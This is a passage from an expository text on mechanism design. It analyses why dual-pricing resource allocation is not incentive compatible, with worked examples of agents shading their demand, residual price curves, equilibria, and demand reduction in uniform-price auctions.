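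Definitions of EPIC for iterative mechanisms also differ in which deviations they cover. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) compares truthful behavior only with behaving consistently as if one had a different valuation. Gao and Tang (2025), in *Private From Whom?*, compare it with anything the agent could do, which is the comparison a center needs if it cannot control the agents. They also show that if the designer prunes the mechanism by deleting every branch that truthful agents would never reach, any remaining deviation amounts to imitating some other valuation. A pruned mechanism is therefore EPIC whenever its final allocations and payments would be DSIC in a direct mechanism.

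How much pruning removes depends on what the center knows about the valuations. If it knows that they all have the form a_i·x − x²/2, an answer of 10 at a price of 0 implies that a_1 = 10, so the only acceptable answer at a price of 2.4 is 7.6. The later rounds then add no information, and the scheme is effectively a direct mechanism in which each agent sends one number. If the center knows only that valuations are concave, agent 1 may answer anything from 0 to 10 at a price of 2.4.

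The center must also decide what happens if an agent's answers keep the price from settling. Without such a rule, the agent's payoff in that case is undefined and can't be compared with the payoff from answering truthfully. Under the rule Gao and colleagues use, no one receives or pays anything if the price doesn't settle.

### The taxation principle

Checking DSIC directly requires comparing every possible lie with the truth. The *taxation principle* gives a simpler test. A mechanism is DSIC exactly when it in effect offers each agent a menu of amounts and their payments that depends only on the others' reports, and always gives the agent the option that is best according to its own report.

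Truthful reporting is optimal if an agent's report cannot change the menu and a truthful report gets the agent the best item on it, because a lie could only get the agent a different item from the same menu.

For the other direction, take a DSIC mechanism and hold the others' reports fixed. Suppose two reports by agent i lead to the same amount but different payments. An agent whose truthful report led to the higher payment would send the other report instead, which contradicts DSIC. So each amount has a single payment, and these pairs form the menu. If a truthful report did not give the agent its favorite item on the menu, the agent would send a report that did, which again contradicts DSIC. The menu omits amounts that the agent cannot obtain with any report.

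Novikov traces a version of this theorem to 1985 work by Burkov and Enaleev on planning in organizations, and notes that Western economists developed the same idea separately. Dobzinski (2016), in *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, proves that truthful agents also face such menus in EPIC mechanisms, including iterative ones. In these mechanisms, the menu depends on the others' true valuations.

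The simplest menu is a price that the center fixes before any agent reports. If the center happened to choose 4 in the three-agent example, the amounts and payments would be the same as under dual pricing, and truthful reporting would be a dominant strategy as long as the requests fit within the capacity.

If the center instead fixed the price at 3, the agents would want 7, 5 and 3 units, or 15 in total, and the center would have to ration them without letting any agent's report change its own menu. The *uniform rule* grants every request up to a common cap. With a cap of 4.5, the agents get 4.5, 4.5 and 3 units. Agent 1 can choose any amount up to 4.5 units at a price of 3 each, and it cannot raise that limit by asking for more. Truthful reporting is still dominant, because an agent with a concave valuation prefers an amount closer to the one it wants. But the total value is 74.25 instead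 of 76, which shows that a mechanism can be DSIC without being efficient.

### Dual pricing as a menu

Under dual pricing an agent pays λx, and λ depends on the agent's own report. This is a reason to suspect that the agent's report can change its menu, which it should not be able to do, but it is not proof. In a second-price auction a bidder's payment also depends on its own bid, since it jumps from zero to the highest rival bid when the bidder wins. But the bidder's menu is the same whatever it bids. It can get the item at the highest rival bid, or get nothing and pay nothing.

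So we need to find the menu. Suppose agents 2 and 3 report truthfully, and agent 1 ends up with x units. The other two together demand 14 − 2λ, and the price must bring this down to the remaining 12 − x units. Hence

λ = 1 + x/2,  and agent 1 pays  λx = x + x²/2.

This holds for amounts up to 10 units, where agent 3 drops out. The payment depends only on the amount and the others' reports, so dual pricing offers agent 1 a fixed menu, and agent 1's report affects the price only by changing which item it gets.

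The remaining condition is that agent 1 receives its favorite item, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Caragiannis and colleagues prove, for their family of dual-pricing mechanisms, that each agent gets the amount that maximizes its reported valuation minus λx, with λ held at its final value. In the example, this amount is the best choice from a menu where x units cost 4x. On the actual menu, x units cost x + x²/2. Buying 6 units costs 24 on both menus, but 5 units cost 20 on the first and only 17.5 on the second. An amount that is best at a constant price need not be best on a menu where smaller amounts cost less per unit.

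To prove that dual pricing is not incentive compatible, one must still find an item that the agent prefers to the one it gets by reporting truthfully, and a report that obtains it. Gao and colleagues prove that this is possible except in narrow cases. One could avoid the problem by assuming that agents are price takers, to whom the two menus look the same. Novikov describes a Russian research tradition that has long used this assumption, calling it the "weak influence hypothesis". He stresses that it is a claim about how agents behave, unlike a theorem that the gain from lying shrinks as the market grows.

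### The revelation principle and what it leaves out

Economists often study only direct, truthful mechanisms because of the *revelation principle*. An equilibrium of a mechanism is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. Under the principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism that produces the same result with truthful reporting as an equilibrium. In this direct mechanism, the center asks for each agent's valuation and then plays the strategy that the agent would have used in the original mechanism. An agent gains nothing by lying, because the center would then play the strategy for a different valuation.

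Truthfulness obtained in this way need not improve the outcome. Suppose agents understate their demand under dual pricing. The center could instead collect their true valuations and understate their demand for them. Everyone would then report truthfully, but the resources would be divided as inefficiently as before.

The construction also requires each agent's strategy to depend only on its own valuation. Novikov points out that it can fail if the agents know one another's valuations and adapt their strategies to them. An agent that lies to the center would then also change the strategies the center plays for the other agents, and might gain from that.

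Even where the principle holds, it doesn't account for how much communication a mechanism needs. Dobzinski and colleagues study a version of this problem in which two agents with decreasing marginal values share m identical, indivisible units. An EPIC mechanism can find the efficient division with a number of bits that grows only as a power of log m, while any DSIC mechanism needs at least on the order of m·log m bits. For a million units, log m is about 20 and m·log m is about 20 million. These results assume that every agent sees every message. Most of the extra communication comes from requiring exact efficiency, since a DSIC mechanism can come within any fixed percentage of the best total value with little communication.

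Privacy is another omission. In a sealed second-price auction, the auctioneer learns every bidder's value. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, so the auctioneer never learns how high the winner would have gone. Gao and Tang show that the bidders learn the same about one another in both formats, so the ascending auction is strictly better for privacy. Often, though, reducing what the center learns increases what the agents learn about one another. A center that asks only the questions it needs must base them on earlier answers, so the questions reveal something about those answers. Each new price in dual decomposition reveals information in this way, as in agent 2's calculation above.

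In a direct mechanism, the center also does all the computing. Tanaka and colleagues add that the center needs a secure link to every agent, which some networks lack.

Under the revelation principle, truthful reporting is an equilibrium, but there may be others. In a sealed second-price auction, suppose a bidder who values the item at 5 bids 100, and a bidder who values it at 10 bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second could win only by paying 100. Neither gains by changing its bid, so this is an equilibrium, even though the item goes to the bidder who values it less. Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the designer assumes that agents will play the designer's favorite equilibrium. However, if valuations are private and statistically independent, a designer who can set payments freely can make truthful reporting the only equilibrium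 while giving up an arbitrarily small part of its own payoff.

### Which standard to demand

When agents with private valuations each send one sealed report, a designer should require dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC), since ex post incentive compatibility (EPIC) would impose the same inequalities. Under DSIC, agents also don't need to predict one another's behavior.

EPIC is the usual target for iterative schemes. Tanaka and colleagues adopt it because DSIC is often hard to achieve in such schemes. EPIC is a reasonable standard when agents run software that the center supplies, or when they learn little about one another's answers. It is riskier with a few rivals who watch each other closely and might follow rules like bidder 2's. In that case, the center can collect their plans in advance.

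The Bayesian standard requires the agents to share a forecast of demand. An operator with years of usage records might have one for an ordinary week, but not for the week in which a large new project starts. The standard also fits iterative schemes poorly. Gao and Tang warn that agents may learn about each other between rounds, so a mechanism that is Bayesian incentive compatible with sealed reports may not remain so. The approximate standard suits large populations, provided that someone has bounded ε for the agents with the most influence on the price.

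EPIC is the most useful standard for showing that a scheme fails. A scheme violates EPIC if, for even one set of valuations, an agent gains by lying while all the others tell the truth. Such an example also rules out DSIC, and it doesn't depend on strange behavior by the other agents.

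## How to test whether an agent gains by misreporting

Under dual pricing, finding an agent's best lie against truthful opponents only requires searching over one number, the amount the agent ends up with. The calculation needs every agent's true valuation, so a designer testing a scheme before launch has to assume plausible valuations.

### The procedure

The test for a chosen agent i has four steps.

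1. Assume that every other agent reports truthfully.
2. For each amount x that agent i might take, find the price at which the others demand exactly the remaining C − x. The result, λ(x), is agent i's *residual price curve*.
3. Find the x that maximizes v_i(x) − λ(x)·x.
4. Compare this maximum with agent i's truthful payoff. If the maximum is higher, find a report that leads to that x.

In the three-agent example, agent 1's residual price curve is the formula used to build its menu, λ = 1 + x/2 for amounts x up to 10 units. If demand has no simple formula, the designer can compute the curve point by point by running the price update without agent 1 and reducing the capacity by the amount set aside for it. For example, setting aside 4.5 units for agent 1 leaves 7.5 for agents 2 and 3, and the price settles at 3.25.

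Agent 1's payoff along the curve is

10x − x²/2 − (1 + x/2)x = 9x − x².

Agent 1's payoff is largest at x = 4.5, where it equals 20.25, compared with 18 when it reports truthfully. To receive 4.5 units, agent 1 needs to report a valuation whose marginal value at that quantity is 3.25. If reports must have the form a·x − x²/2, it reports a_1 = 7.75 instead of 10.

| Reported a_1 | Amount | Price | True payoff |
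|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| 7.75 | 4.5 | 3.25 | 20.25 |
| 8.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 20 |
| 10 (truth) | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| 11.5 | 7 | 4.5 | 14 |

Any report between 5.5 and 10 gives agent 1 a higher payoff than the truthful one. Overstating lowers its payoff, because a seventh unit also raises the price of the other six.

Step 3 has to use the true valuation. If the designer used the reported valuation, 7.75x − x²/2, they would calculate a payoff of about 10 from the best lie and wrongly conclude that lying reduces agent 1's payoff by nearly half.

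Agent 1's best lie also benefits the other agents, so no agent has a reason to complain about it. Agent 2's payoff rises from 8 to 11.28 and agent 3's from 2 to 3.78, because both buy more at a lower price. The center's revenue falls from 48 to 39. Total value falls by about 2%, from 76 to 74.31, because the units agent 1 gives up are worth between 4 and 5.5 each to it but only between 3.25 and 4 to the agents who get them.

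### Why a small understatement usually pays

Gao and colleagues use three lemmas to prove that the example is typical. They assume that valuations are smooth and strictly concave and that the other agents report truthfully.

Lemma 1 is that an agent never gains from a report that raises the price. Suppose truthful reporting gives the agent x* at price λ*, and a lie gives it x at a higher price λ. Then

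v(x) − λx ≤ v(x) − λ*x ≤ v(x*) − λ*x*.

The first inequality holds because the agent would rather pay λ* than λ for the same amount, and the second because x* is its best amount at λ*. In the example, 7 units would give agent 1 a payoff of only 17.5 even at the old price of 4, and they give it 14 at the actual price of 4.5.

Lemma 2 is that an agent with a positive share can lower the price by reporting a lower marginal value at every amount, for instance by multiplying its whole valuation by 0.9. If the price did not fall, the other agents would ask for no more than before and this agent would ask for less, so some of the resource would be left over. But a leftover is possible only at a price of zero, and the price would still be at or above its old, positive level.

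By Lemma 3, an agent gains from lowering the price a little. Suppose agent 1 takes d units less than its truthful 6. A truthful agent buys until the last bit is worth only its price, so the units agent 1 gives up were worth only slightly more to it than their price of 4, and it loses d²/2 in total. In return, the price falls by d/2 on each of the 6 − d units it still buys. For d = 0.1, agent 1 loses 0.005 and saves 0.295. As d shrinks, the loss shrinks with its square and the saving only in proportion to d, so the agent always gains from a small enough reduction.

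Gao and colleagues separately treat the case in which one agent gets everything. Suppose three agents share a single unit, and agent 1 gets all of it at a price of 9, its marginal value there, although agent 2 would pay a price of at most 8 for any of it. Agent 1 can report a_1 = 9, keep the whole unit, and pay 8. Its payoff rises from 0.5 to 1.5 at the center's expense, with no loss of efficiency.

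It follows that dual pricing is not EPIC, and therefore not DSIC (their Theorem 1). The example of agent 1 already proves this, but the lemmas also show that the incentive to misreport exists for almost every set of valuations, and for small users as well as large ones.

They also simulated eight pairs of nearby devices that transmit directly to each other and share a limit on total power. They varied each pair's reported valuation in turn while the other seven pairs reported truthfully. In all eight cases, the pair could get a higher payoff by misreporting, and it received less power with every misreport that raised its payoff.

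### How much the best lie gains

At the best point on the residual price curve,

v_i′(x) = λ(x) + λ′(x)·x.

The right-hand side is what one more unit costs the agent, which is that unit's price plus the resulting price increase on all the units the agent already buys. A truthful agent ignores the second term.

Let s be the slope of the residual price curve, c the rate at which the agent's marginal value falls, and x* its truthful amount. If both the curve and the marginal value are straight lines, then

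best reduction = s·x* / (c + 2s),  gain = (s·x*)² / (2(c + 2s)).

Every agent in the three-agent example has s = 1/2 and c = 1. The table gives each agent's best lie when the other two are truthful.

| | Truthful amount | Best amount | Best report | Price | Truthful payoff | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 7.75 | 3.25 | 18 | 20.25 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 9 |
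| Agent 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 5.25 | 3.75 | 2 | 2.25 |

Each agent does best by taking a quarter less, which raises its payoff by one eighth. But agent 1 gains nine times as much money as agent 3, because the gain grows with the square of the amount. If working out a lie takes effort equivalent to 0.5 in money, agents 1 and 2 will lie and agent 3 won't.

The same test explains the two-agent example from Tanaka and colleagues, where each agent bears a cost of (1 − x)² for receiving x and the first gained by asking for one third of the shared unit. If the first agent takes x, the second accepts the remaining 1 − x at a price of 2x. The first agent's total cost is therefore

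(1 − x)² + 2x² = 1 − 2x + 3x²,

which is lowest at exactly x = 1/3. No other request would have saved it more.

Agents that sell to the center can gain by holding back supply, just as buyers can gain by holding back demand. An example in *A Faithful Distributed Implementation of Dual Decomposition and Average Consensus Algorithms* (Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort, 2013) amounts to two agents who must together produce one unit of a good, where producing x costs an agent x²/2. If both follow the algorithm, each produces half a unit at a rate of 1/2 and makes a profit of 1/8. If the first produces only a third, the rate has to rise to 2/3 before the second will produce the rest, and the first agent's profit rises to 1/6.

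### When truthful reporting is still best

Gao and colleagues name two exceptions. One is an oversupplied resource. Every agent gets as much of it as it wants for free, so none can gain by misreporting. This holds whenever the price is zero, even if there is no surplus. In the three-agent example, a capacity of exactly 24 leaves nothing over, but the price is still zero and no agent can lower it.

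The other exception is an agent that has been priced out. When the capacity is 2, the price is 8. Agent 3 could get some of the resource by exaggerating, but it would pay at least 8 per unit for something it values at no more than 6.

They conclude that truthful reporting is optimal for an agent only in these two cases, which is slightly too strong. Their proof of Lemma 3 relies on the agent's marginal value being equal to the price. But their model caps how much each agent may receive, and an agent at its cap can have a marginal value well above the price. Such an agent loses noticeable value by giving up even a small amount of the resource.

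A small counterexample, which is not in their paper, shows the difference. Two agents share 1 unit, neither may take more than 0.6, and their valuations are

v_1(x) = 10x − x²,  v_2(x) = 2x − x².

If both agents are truthful, agent 1 takes its maximum of 0.6 and agent 2 takes 0.4. The price is 1.2, agent 2's marginal value. Agent 1's marginal value is 8.8, and its payoff is 5.64 − 0.72 = 4.92. Between 0.4 and 0.6 units, agent 1's residual price curve is λ = 2x, so its payoff is 10x − 3x², which rises up to the cap. If agent 1 takes less than 0.4, agent 2 reaches its own cap, some of the resource is left over, and the price drops to zero. Even at that price, agent 1's payoff is below 3.84. Agent 1 therefore cannot gain by misreporting, although the price is positive and it has the larger share.

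The drop to zero also shows why step 3 has to search the whole curve. Agent 1's payoff has a second peak just below 0.4 units, and a search that starts there and takes small steps could stop at 3.84.

A cap stops an agent from gaining by misreporting only if it is tight enough. Suppose only agent 1 has a cap in the three-agent example. With a cap of 5 units, agent 1 gets a payoff of 20 by reporting truthfully, and can still gain a little by misreporting to take 4.5 units. With a cap of 4.5 or less, it does best by reporting truthfully. In general, the agent's marginal value at the cap must be at least λ + s·x, the full cost of one more unit.

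A sharp bend in the valuation has the same effect as a cap. Suppose agent 1 runs a job that needs exactly 6 units, so each unit up to the sixth is worth 10 and further units are worth nothing. The price is still 4 if everyone is truthful. By giving up a small amount, agent 1 would save at most 7 per unit given up, including what it saves from the lower price on the units it keeps, but would lose 10 per unit in value. Gao and colleagues exclude such valuations by assuming smoothness, but a team whose training job needs a fixed number of chips may well have one.

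Lemma 3 also requires the residual price curve to slope upward. If a fourth agent joins the example and values every unit at exactly 4, up to 12 units, the truthful result is still (6, 4, 2) at a price of 4, and the fourth agent gets nothing. If agent 1 then asks for less, the fourth agent takes what agent 1 leaves, and the price stays at 4. Agent 1's payoff from x units, up to 6, is 6x − x²/2, which is highest at the truthful 6. The fourth agent's demand is *perfectly elastic*, meaning that it would buy any amount at one price and nothing above it. Strict concavity rules out such demand, but a nearly flat residual price curve leaves almost nothing to gain from misreporting, and the curve usually flattens as more agents join.

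None of these cases shows that dual pricing is EPIC in general, because EPIC has to hold for every agent and every set of valuations. Even in the counterexample with caps, agent 2 gains by misreporting. Agent 1 takes 0.6 units at any price up to 8.8, so agent 2 can claim to value the resource at almost nothing and still receive the remaining 0.4. The price then falls from 1.2 to nearly zero, and agent 2's payoff rises from 0.16 to nearly 0.64.

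### Hurwicz's result on competitive markets

Economists found this problem in ordinary markets long before engineers encountered it in networks. Leonid Hurwicz, who had studied price adjustment with Arrow, later asked whether participants would want to follow such a procedure. *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018) traces his interest in mechanisms to the debates over whether a socialist economy could work. Much of that argument was about whether a central system could uncover knowledge scattered among many people and use it well.

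In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the committee for the economics prize credits a 1972 paper by Hurwicz with introducing the notion of incentive compatibility. In the same paper he proved that, in a standard exchange economy, no mechanism has all three of these properties:

- truthful reporting is a dominant strategy;
- no participant ends up worse off than by staying out;
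- the outcome is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no one could be better off without someone else being worse off.

In an exchange economy, people trade goods they already own. If everyone reports honestly, a competitive market has the second and third properties, so it cannot have the first. A trader who pretends to want a little less of a good can buy it at a lower price, as agent 1 does.

Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, strengthened the result by proving that the failures are common. If a mechanism makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy and responds continuously to reports, its outcomes are inefficient for an "open dense" set of preferences. Roughly, any economy is arbitrarily close to one in which the mechanism fails, and the mechanism still fails after small changes to that second economy. Their theorem does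 not cover economies that split into groups with no conflicting interests. Jackson and Barbera (1995) described which rules remain if truthful reporting must be dominant. Under these rules, people trade in a limited number of proportions fixed in advance, much as they would if a center set its price before seeing any reports. These rules stay inefficient even as the economy grows.

Hurwicz's theorem covers every possible mechanism for an exchange economy, whereas Gao and colleagues cover one payment rule. But the theorem does not rule out a truthful and efficient way for a center to divide computing time, because the center is not one of the agents and can keep the money it collects, and the agents' valuations are in money. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes payment rules by Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves that achieve both truthfulness and efficiency when a person's wealth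 does not affect how much they will pay for a good. Dual pricing fails because of how it charges agents, so a different payment rule could succeed.

### Why the center cannot spot the lie

A center has no grounds to punish an agent for understating its demand if the agent's requests all fit a plausible valuation. Suppose the center starts the price at zero and updates it with δ = 0.2, and agent 1 answers as if a_1 were 7.75. Agent 1 asks for 7.75, 5.8 and 5.02 units in the first three rounds, and its requests then approach 4.5. An honest agent whose true valuation was 7.75x − x²/2 would make exactly the same requests, and such an agent could easily exist.

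Gao and colleagues consider only lies in which an agent picks a false valuation that has all the properties of a real one and then answers every price consistently with it. The center cannot detect such a lie from the agent's answers, however many prices it tries. This restriction strengthens their negative result, because agents profit even when limited to lies the center cannot detect.

Knowing how well a device will perform does not reveal the misreport, because the device can still report that good performance matters little to it today. An audit for waste would not detect the misreport either, because agent 1 uses all of its 4.5 units.

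Outside evidence about the valuation would reduce the gain from lying. If past projects showed that a_1 is at least 9, the center could reject any lower report. Agent 1 would then report 9 and receive 5.33 units at a price of 3.67, for a payoff of 19.56. Its gain from lying would fall from 2.25 to 1.56. The center could remove the gain altogether only if it knew the true value, in which case it would not need a report.

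### Strategies that only an iterative scheme allows

An agent in an iterative scheme doesn't have to stick to one false valuation. Gao and colleagues note that its next answer could depend in any way on the previous prices and its honest answers to them. Tanaka and colleagues count every program that an agent could run as a possible strategy. There are far too many strategies to test one by one.

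If the center waits until the price settles, a search over the single number x, agent 1's final amount, covers every program agent 1 could run. Unless the price is zero, it stops moving only when total demand equals capacity. If the other agents are truthful, they must then be asking for exactly 12 − x at the final price. The result therefore lies on the residual price curve whatever program agent 1 ran, and no program can earn it more than 20.25.

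An agent can also find its best amount during the rounds instead of working it out beforehand. In the production example, Tanaka and colleagues let the first agent replace the prescribed answer with its own rule, while the second agent keeps following the algorithm. In each round, the first agent shifts its amount slightly in the direction that improves its payoff, taking into account how the price will respond. The process settles at one third, the same amount the test gives.

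The shortcut fails if the center stops before the price has settled. Suppose it always stops after three rounds, charges the third price, and scales the requests down to fit. A truthful agent 1 then gets 5.72 units at a price of 3.36, for a payoff of 21.6. If agent 1 instead asks for nothing in the first two rounds, the price reaches only 0.64. In the third round it truthfully asks for the 9.36 units it wants at that price and receives 5.09 after scaling, for a payoff of 34.7. This lie gains about 13, compared with 2.25 for the best lie when the price settles.

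The center can at least detect this misreport, because agent 1 asked for nothing at a price of 0.4 but for 9.36 units at 0.64, and honest demand never rises with the price. A designer who wants a fixed number of rounds should therefore reject inconsistent answers and test the scheme round by round instead of relying on the residual price curve.

If the center divides a new supply in every period and carries the price over to the next, an agent has another reason to hold back, because consuming less now lowers the prices it will face later, as *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025) points out.

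### What an agent needs to know to profit

An agent can tell which way to lie without knowing anything about the others, because the lemmas hold whatever the others' valuations are. Gao and colleagues remark that a rational user could derive the lemmas itself and realize that the truth is unlikely to be its best report.

Choosing the size of the lie takes a little more. Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out that when agents submit demand functions, each needs to predict only the sum of the others' reports, not the individual ones. In the three-agent example, agent 1 needs even less. Its best amount satisfies

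10 − x = λ + x/2,  so  x = (2/3)(10 − λ).

Agent 1's honest demand is 10 − λ, and its best rule is to ask for two thirds of that at every price. It then gets 4.5 units at a price of 3.25, as before. The rule does not depend on a_2 or a_3, so it stays optimal if the other agents' valuations are higher or lower, as long as both still buy something. Agent 1 needs to know only how strongly the others' demand reacts to the price. Its answers also look honest, because an agent whose true valuation was 10x − 0.75x² would give the same ones.

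Agent 1 can gain by misreporting even if it has only a rough estimate of the slope of its residual price curve. Reporting honestly gives it a payoff of 18. If it thinks the curve is twice as steep as it is, it asks for half of its honest demand and gets 19.44. If it thinks the curve is half as steep, it asks for four fifths and gets 19.84.

In an iterative scheme, agent 1 can measure the slope of the others' demand instead of guessing it. Suppose agent 1 knows the capacity and the step size and answers the first two prices honestly. When the price moves from 0 to 2.4, agent 1 can infer that the others asked for 14 units at a price of zero. The next move, to 3.36, implies that they asked for 9.2 units at 2.4. Their demand therefore falls by 2 units for each unit of price, which gives agent 1 its residual price curve. From the third round on, it asks for 4.5 units, and the price settles at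 3.25. Its requests of 10, 7.6 and 4.5 units fall as the price rises, so they fit some concave valuation.

This plan works only if the center knows little about the form of the valuations. If the center knows that every valuation has the form a·x − x²/2, an agent's first answer determines all its later ones, so agent 1 would have to choose its lie before learning anything about the other agents.

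Even so, an agent that understates its marginal values would risk little. Postlewaite and Schmeidler count as an advantage of honest demand functions that an agent never ends up worse off than if it had not taken part. An agent that understates under dual pricing has the same protection. It never pays more per unit than its true marginal value for the last small amount it receives, and if its valuation is concave, all its earlier units are worth at least that much. If it understates too far, it can get a smaller payoff than it would by reporting truthfully, but it cannot make a loss.

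The two-thirds rule is agent 1's best response to two honest agents. If agents 2 and 3 also ask for two thirds of what they want, their demand reacts less to the price. This makes agent 1's residual price curve steeper, so agent 1 does best by asking for less than two thirds of what it wants.

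## What is lost when every agent misreports

Agents 2 and 3 have the same reason to lie as agent 1. To predict what happens when all three lie, economists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of reports in which no agent can gain by changing only its own report.

Suppose first that the center knows that every valuation has the form a·x − x²/2, so an agent can lie only about its number a_i. Whatever number an agent sends, its requests fall by one unit when the price rises by one. Each agent's residual price curve therefore keeps its slope of 1/2, so its best amount is still two thirds of its honest demand at the final price:

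x_i = (2/3)(a_i − λ).

The three amounts must add up to 12, which gives (2/3)(24 − 3λ) = 12 and a price of 2.

| | True a_i | Reported a_i | Amount (if all truthful) | Payoff (if all truthful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 7.33 | 5.33 (6) | 28.44 (18) |
| Agent 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 (4) | 16 (8) |
| Agent 3 | 6 | 4.67 | 2.67 (2) | 7.11 (2) |

When all three agents understate their demand, the price falls from 4 to 2, and the center's revenue falls from 48 to 24. Total value falls only from 76 to 75.56, or about 0.6%, and every agent is better off than if all had reported honestly. Total value is also higher than the 74.31 that results when agent 1 lies alone. The effects of the three lies largely cancel out, so agent 1 gives up only 0.67 units instead of 1.5.

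The agents can reach this equilibrium without knowing one another's valuations. Suppose they share 12 units every week, and each agent chooses the report that would have been best against the others' reports from the week before. An agent can work out the sum of those reports from that week's price and the amount it received. If everyone starts by reporting honestly, the price goes from 4 to 2.5, then to 2.13 and 2.03.

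### Why revenue and value have to be measured separately

An agent's *shading* is the gap between its marginal value and the price. In this equilibrium the shading is x_i/2, or 2.67, 2 and 1.33 for the three agents. The three marginal values average (24 − 12)/3 = 4 however the 12 units are divided, so the price is 4 minus the average shading. Revenue therefore depends on the average shading, while the loss of value depends only on how much the shading differs between agents.

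If all three agents had a_i = 8, they would shade equally. Each would still get 4 units, but the price would fall from 4 to 2, so the center would lose half its revenue with no loss of efficiency. A center therefore can't infer its revenue from finding that its allocation is 99% efficient, or infer waste from low revenue.

If the agents are departments of one firm, the center may not mind collecting less. But it may also use the price to decide whether to add capacity. Raising the capacity from 12 to 13 units would add about 3.83 to total value, whether or not the agents lie. If the agents reported honestly, the price would be 4, close to that value, but the equilibrium price is 2. A center that relied on the equilibrium price would wrongly decide against adding a unit at a cost of 3.

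The loss of value can be larger than in the example. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss*, study a network link that can carry more traffic at a higher cost. Users choose how much to send, and the price equals the marginal cost of the total traffic. If marginal cost rises in a straight line, the equilibrium loses at most a third of the best achievable surplus (value minus cost). For other cost curves, the loss has no such limit.

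Surplus can fall by a third when one large user competes with a crowd of tiny ones. Suppose the price equals total use, the large user values each unit at 1, and the crowd values each unit at 2/3. In the efficient outcome, the large user takes 1 unit and the crowd takes nothing, for a surplus of 1/2. In equilibrium, the large user takes only 1/3 of a unit to keep the price down, the crowd takes another 1/3, and the surplus is 1/3.

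### When agents can report any demand curve

If the center knows only that valuations are concave, an agent can also lie about how fast its marginal value falls. Suppose agents 2 and 3 each ask for a fraction k of their honest demand at every price. Their combined requests then fall by 2k when the price rises by one, so agent 1's residual price curve has slope 1/(2k), and its best amount satisfies

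10 − x = λ + x/(2k),  so  x = (10 − λ) · 2k/(2k + 1).

When the other agents are honest, k = 1 and agent 1 again asks for two-thirds of its honest demand. If the others also ask for two-thirds, agent 1 asks for 4/7. The fractions stop shrinking at one half, where k = 2k/(2k + 1). When everyone asks for half, (24 − 3λ)/2 = 12, so the price λ is zero. The agents get 5, 4 and 3 units, worth 75 in total, and the center collects nothing.

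The price reaches exactly zero because of the numbers in the example. With a capacity of 9, it would fall from 5 to 2. The rule of asking for half, like the two-thirds rule, does not depend on the other agents' a_i or on the capacity, as long as those agents still buy something.

*Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) derives the general version for n bidders whose marginal values fall in a straight line. In the notation of the example, a bidder that already has x units would honestly offer a_i − x for a little more, but in equilibrium it offers a_i − x·(n − 1)/(n − 2). The formula requires at least three bidders. With two, each bidder does best by choosing a smaller fraction than the other, so no such equilibrium exists.

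The agents could also settle on many other demand curves. Suppose they submit these:

- agent 1 asks for 6 units at any price;
- agent 2 asks for 4 − (2/3)(λ − 1);
- agent 3 asks for 2 − (4/3)(λ − 1).

At a price of 1, these requests total 12, and the agents receive the efficient amounts (6, 4, 2). To get one more unit, agent 1 would have to pay 1 for it and raise the price of its other 6 units by 1/2 each, for a total cost of 4. This equals its marginal value, so it has no reason to ask for more or less. The same calculation gives 4 for agents 2 and 3, so the three curves form an equilibrium.

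Similar curves support the same division at any price from 0 to just below 4, so the center's revenue could be anything from 0 to almost 48. The price can't exceed 4 in any equilibrium, because an agent whose marginal value was below the price would gain by taking less, and the buyers' marginal values average at most 4.

Low prices are stable because the curves are steep. If an agent's rivals barely reduce their requests when the price rises, the agent can get more only by driving the price up sharply, so it doesn't try to. Ausubel and colleagues credit Robert Wilson with first observing, in 1979, that such auctions have many equilibria. Wilson studied *share auctions*, in which bidders submit demand curves for shares of a divisible good.

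In the matching theory for sellers, *supply function equilibria*, each seller submits a curve showing how much it would supply at each price. Paul Klemperer and Margaret Meyer developed the theory in 1989, and economists often apply it to power companies.

Uncertainty about the quantity for sale rules out many of these equilibria. The three curves above are optimal for a capacity of exactly 12. If the capacity turned out to be 9, the price would be 2.5 and agent 1 would still get 6 units, although it would rather take fewer. Asking for half of one's honest demand is optimal at both capacities. According to Ausubel and colleagues, Klemperer and Meyer proved that only one equilibrium with reasonably smooth curves survives if marginal values or costs are straight lines and the uncertainty has no upper limit. If the uncertainty is bounded, several can survive.

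An operator therefore cannot usually predict the price from the valuations alone. Computing bidders' equilibrium strategies is also typically intractable, even when bidders share the same beliefs about one another, and economists have done so only in special cases (Kasberger and Woodward, 2025).

### Auctions of identical items

Much of the evidence on demand reduction comes from auctions of identical, indivisible items. In a *uniform-price auction*, bidders submit one bid per item, the highest bids win, and every winner pays the same price per item, often the highest losing bid. This is dual pricing in whole units, because demand matches supply at that price.

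Suppose two units are for sale. Agent A values its first unit at 10 and its second at 8, and agent B wants one unit, which it values at 6. If both bid honestly, A wins both units at a price of 6, set by B's losing bid, and earns 18 − 12 = 6. If A bids for only one unit, no losing bid remains, so the price is zero and A earns 10. B gets the other unit, which is worth 6 to B but 8 to A, so total value falls from 18 to 16. Revenue falls from 12 to zero.

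A has no reason to bid below its value for the first unit. That bid can set the price only if it loses, in which case A buys nothing and the price doesn't matter to it. A's bid for the second unit can set the price A pays for the first, so A gains by lowering that bid. Bidding less for later units in this way is called *demand reduction*.

Ausubel and colleagues show how far it can go when bidders don't know each other's values. Two bidders compete for two units. Each values both units equally, at an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. Suppose bidder 2 bids its true value for one unit and zero for the other, and bidder 1, with value v, considers raising its second bid from b to b + ε. There are two effects:

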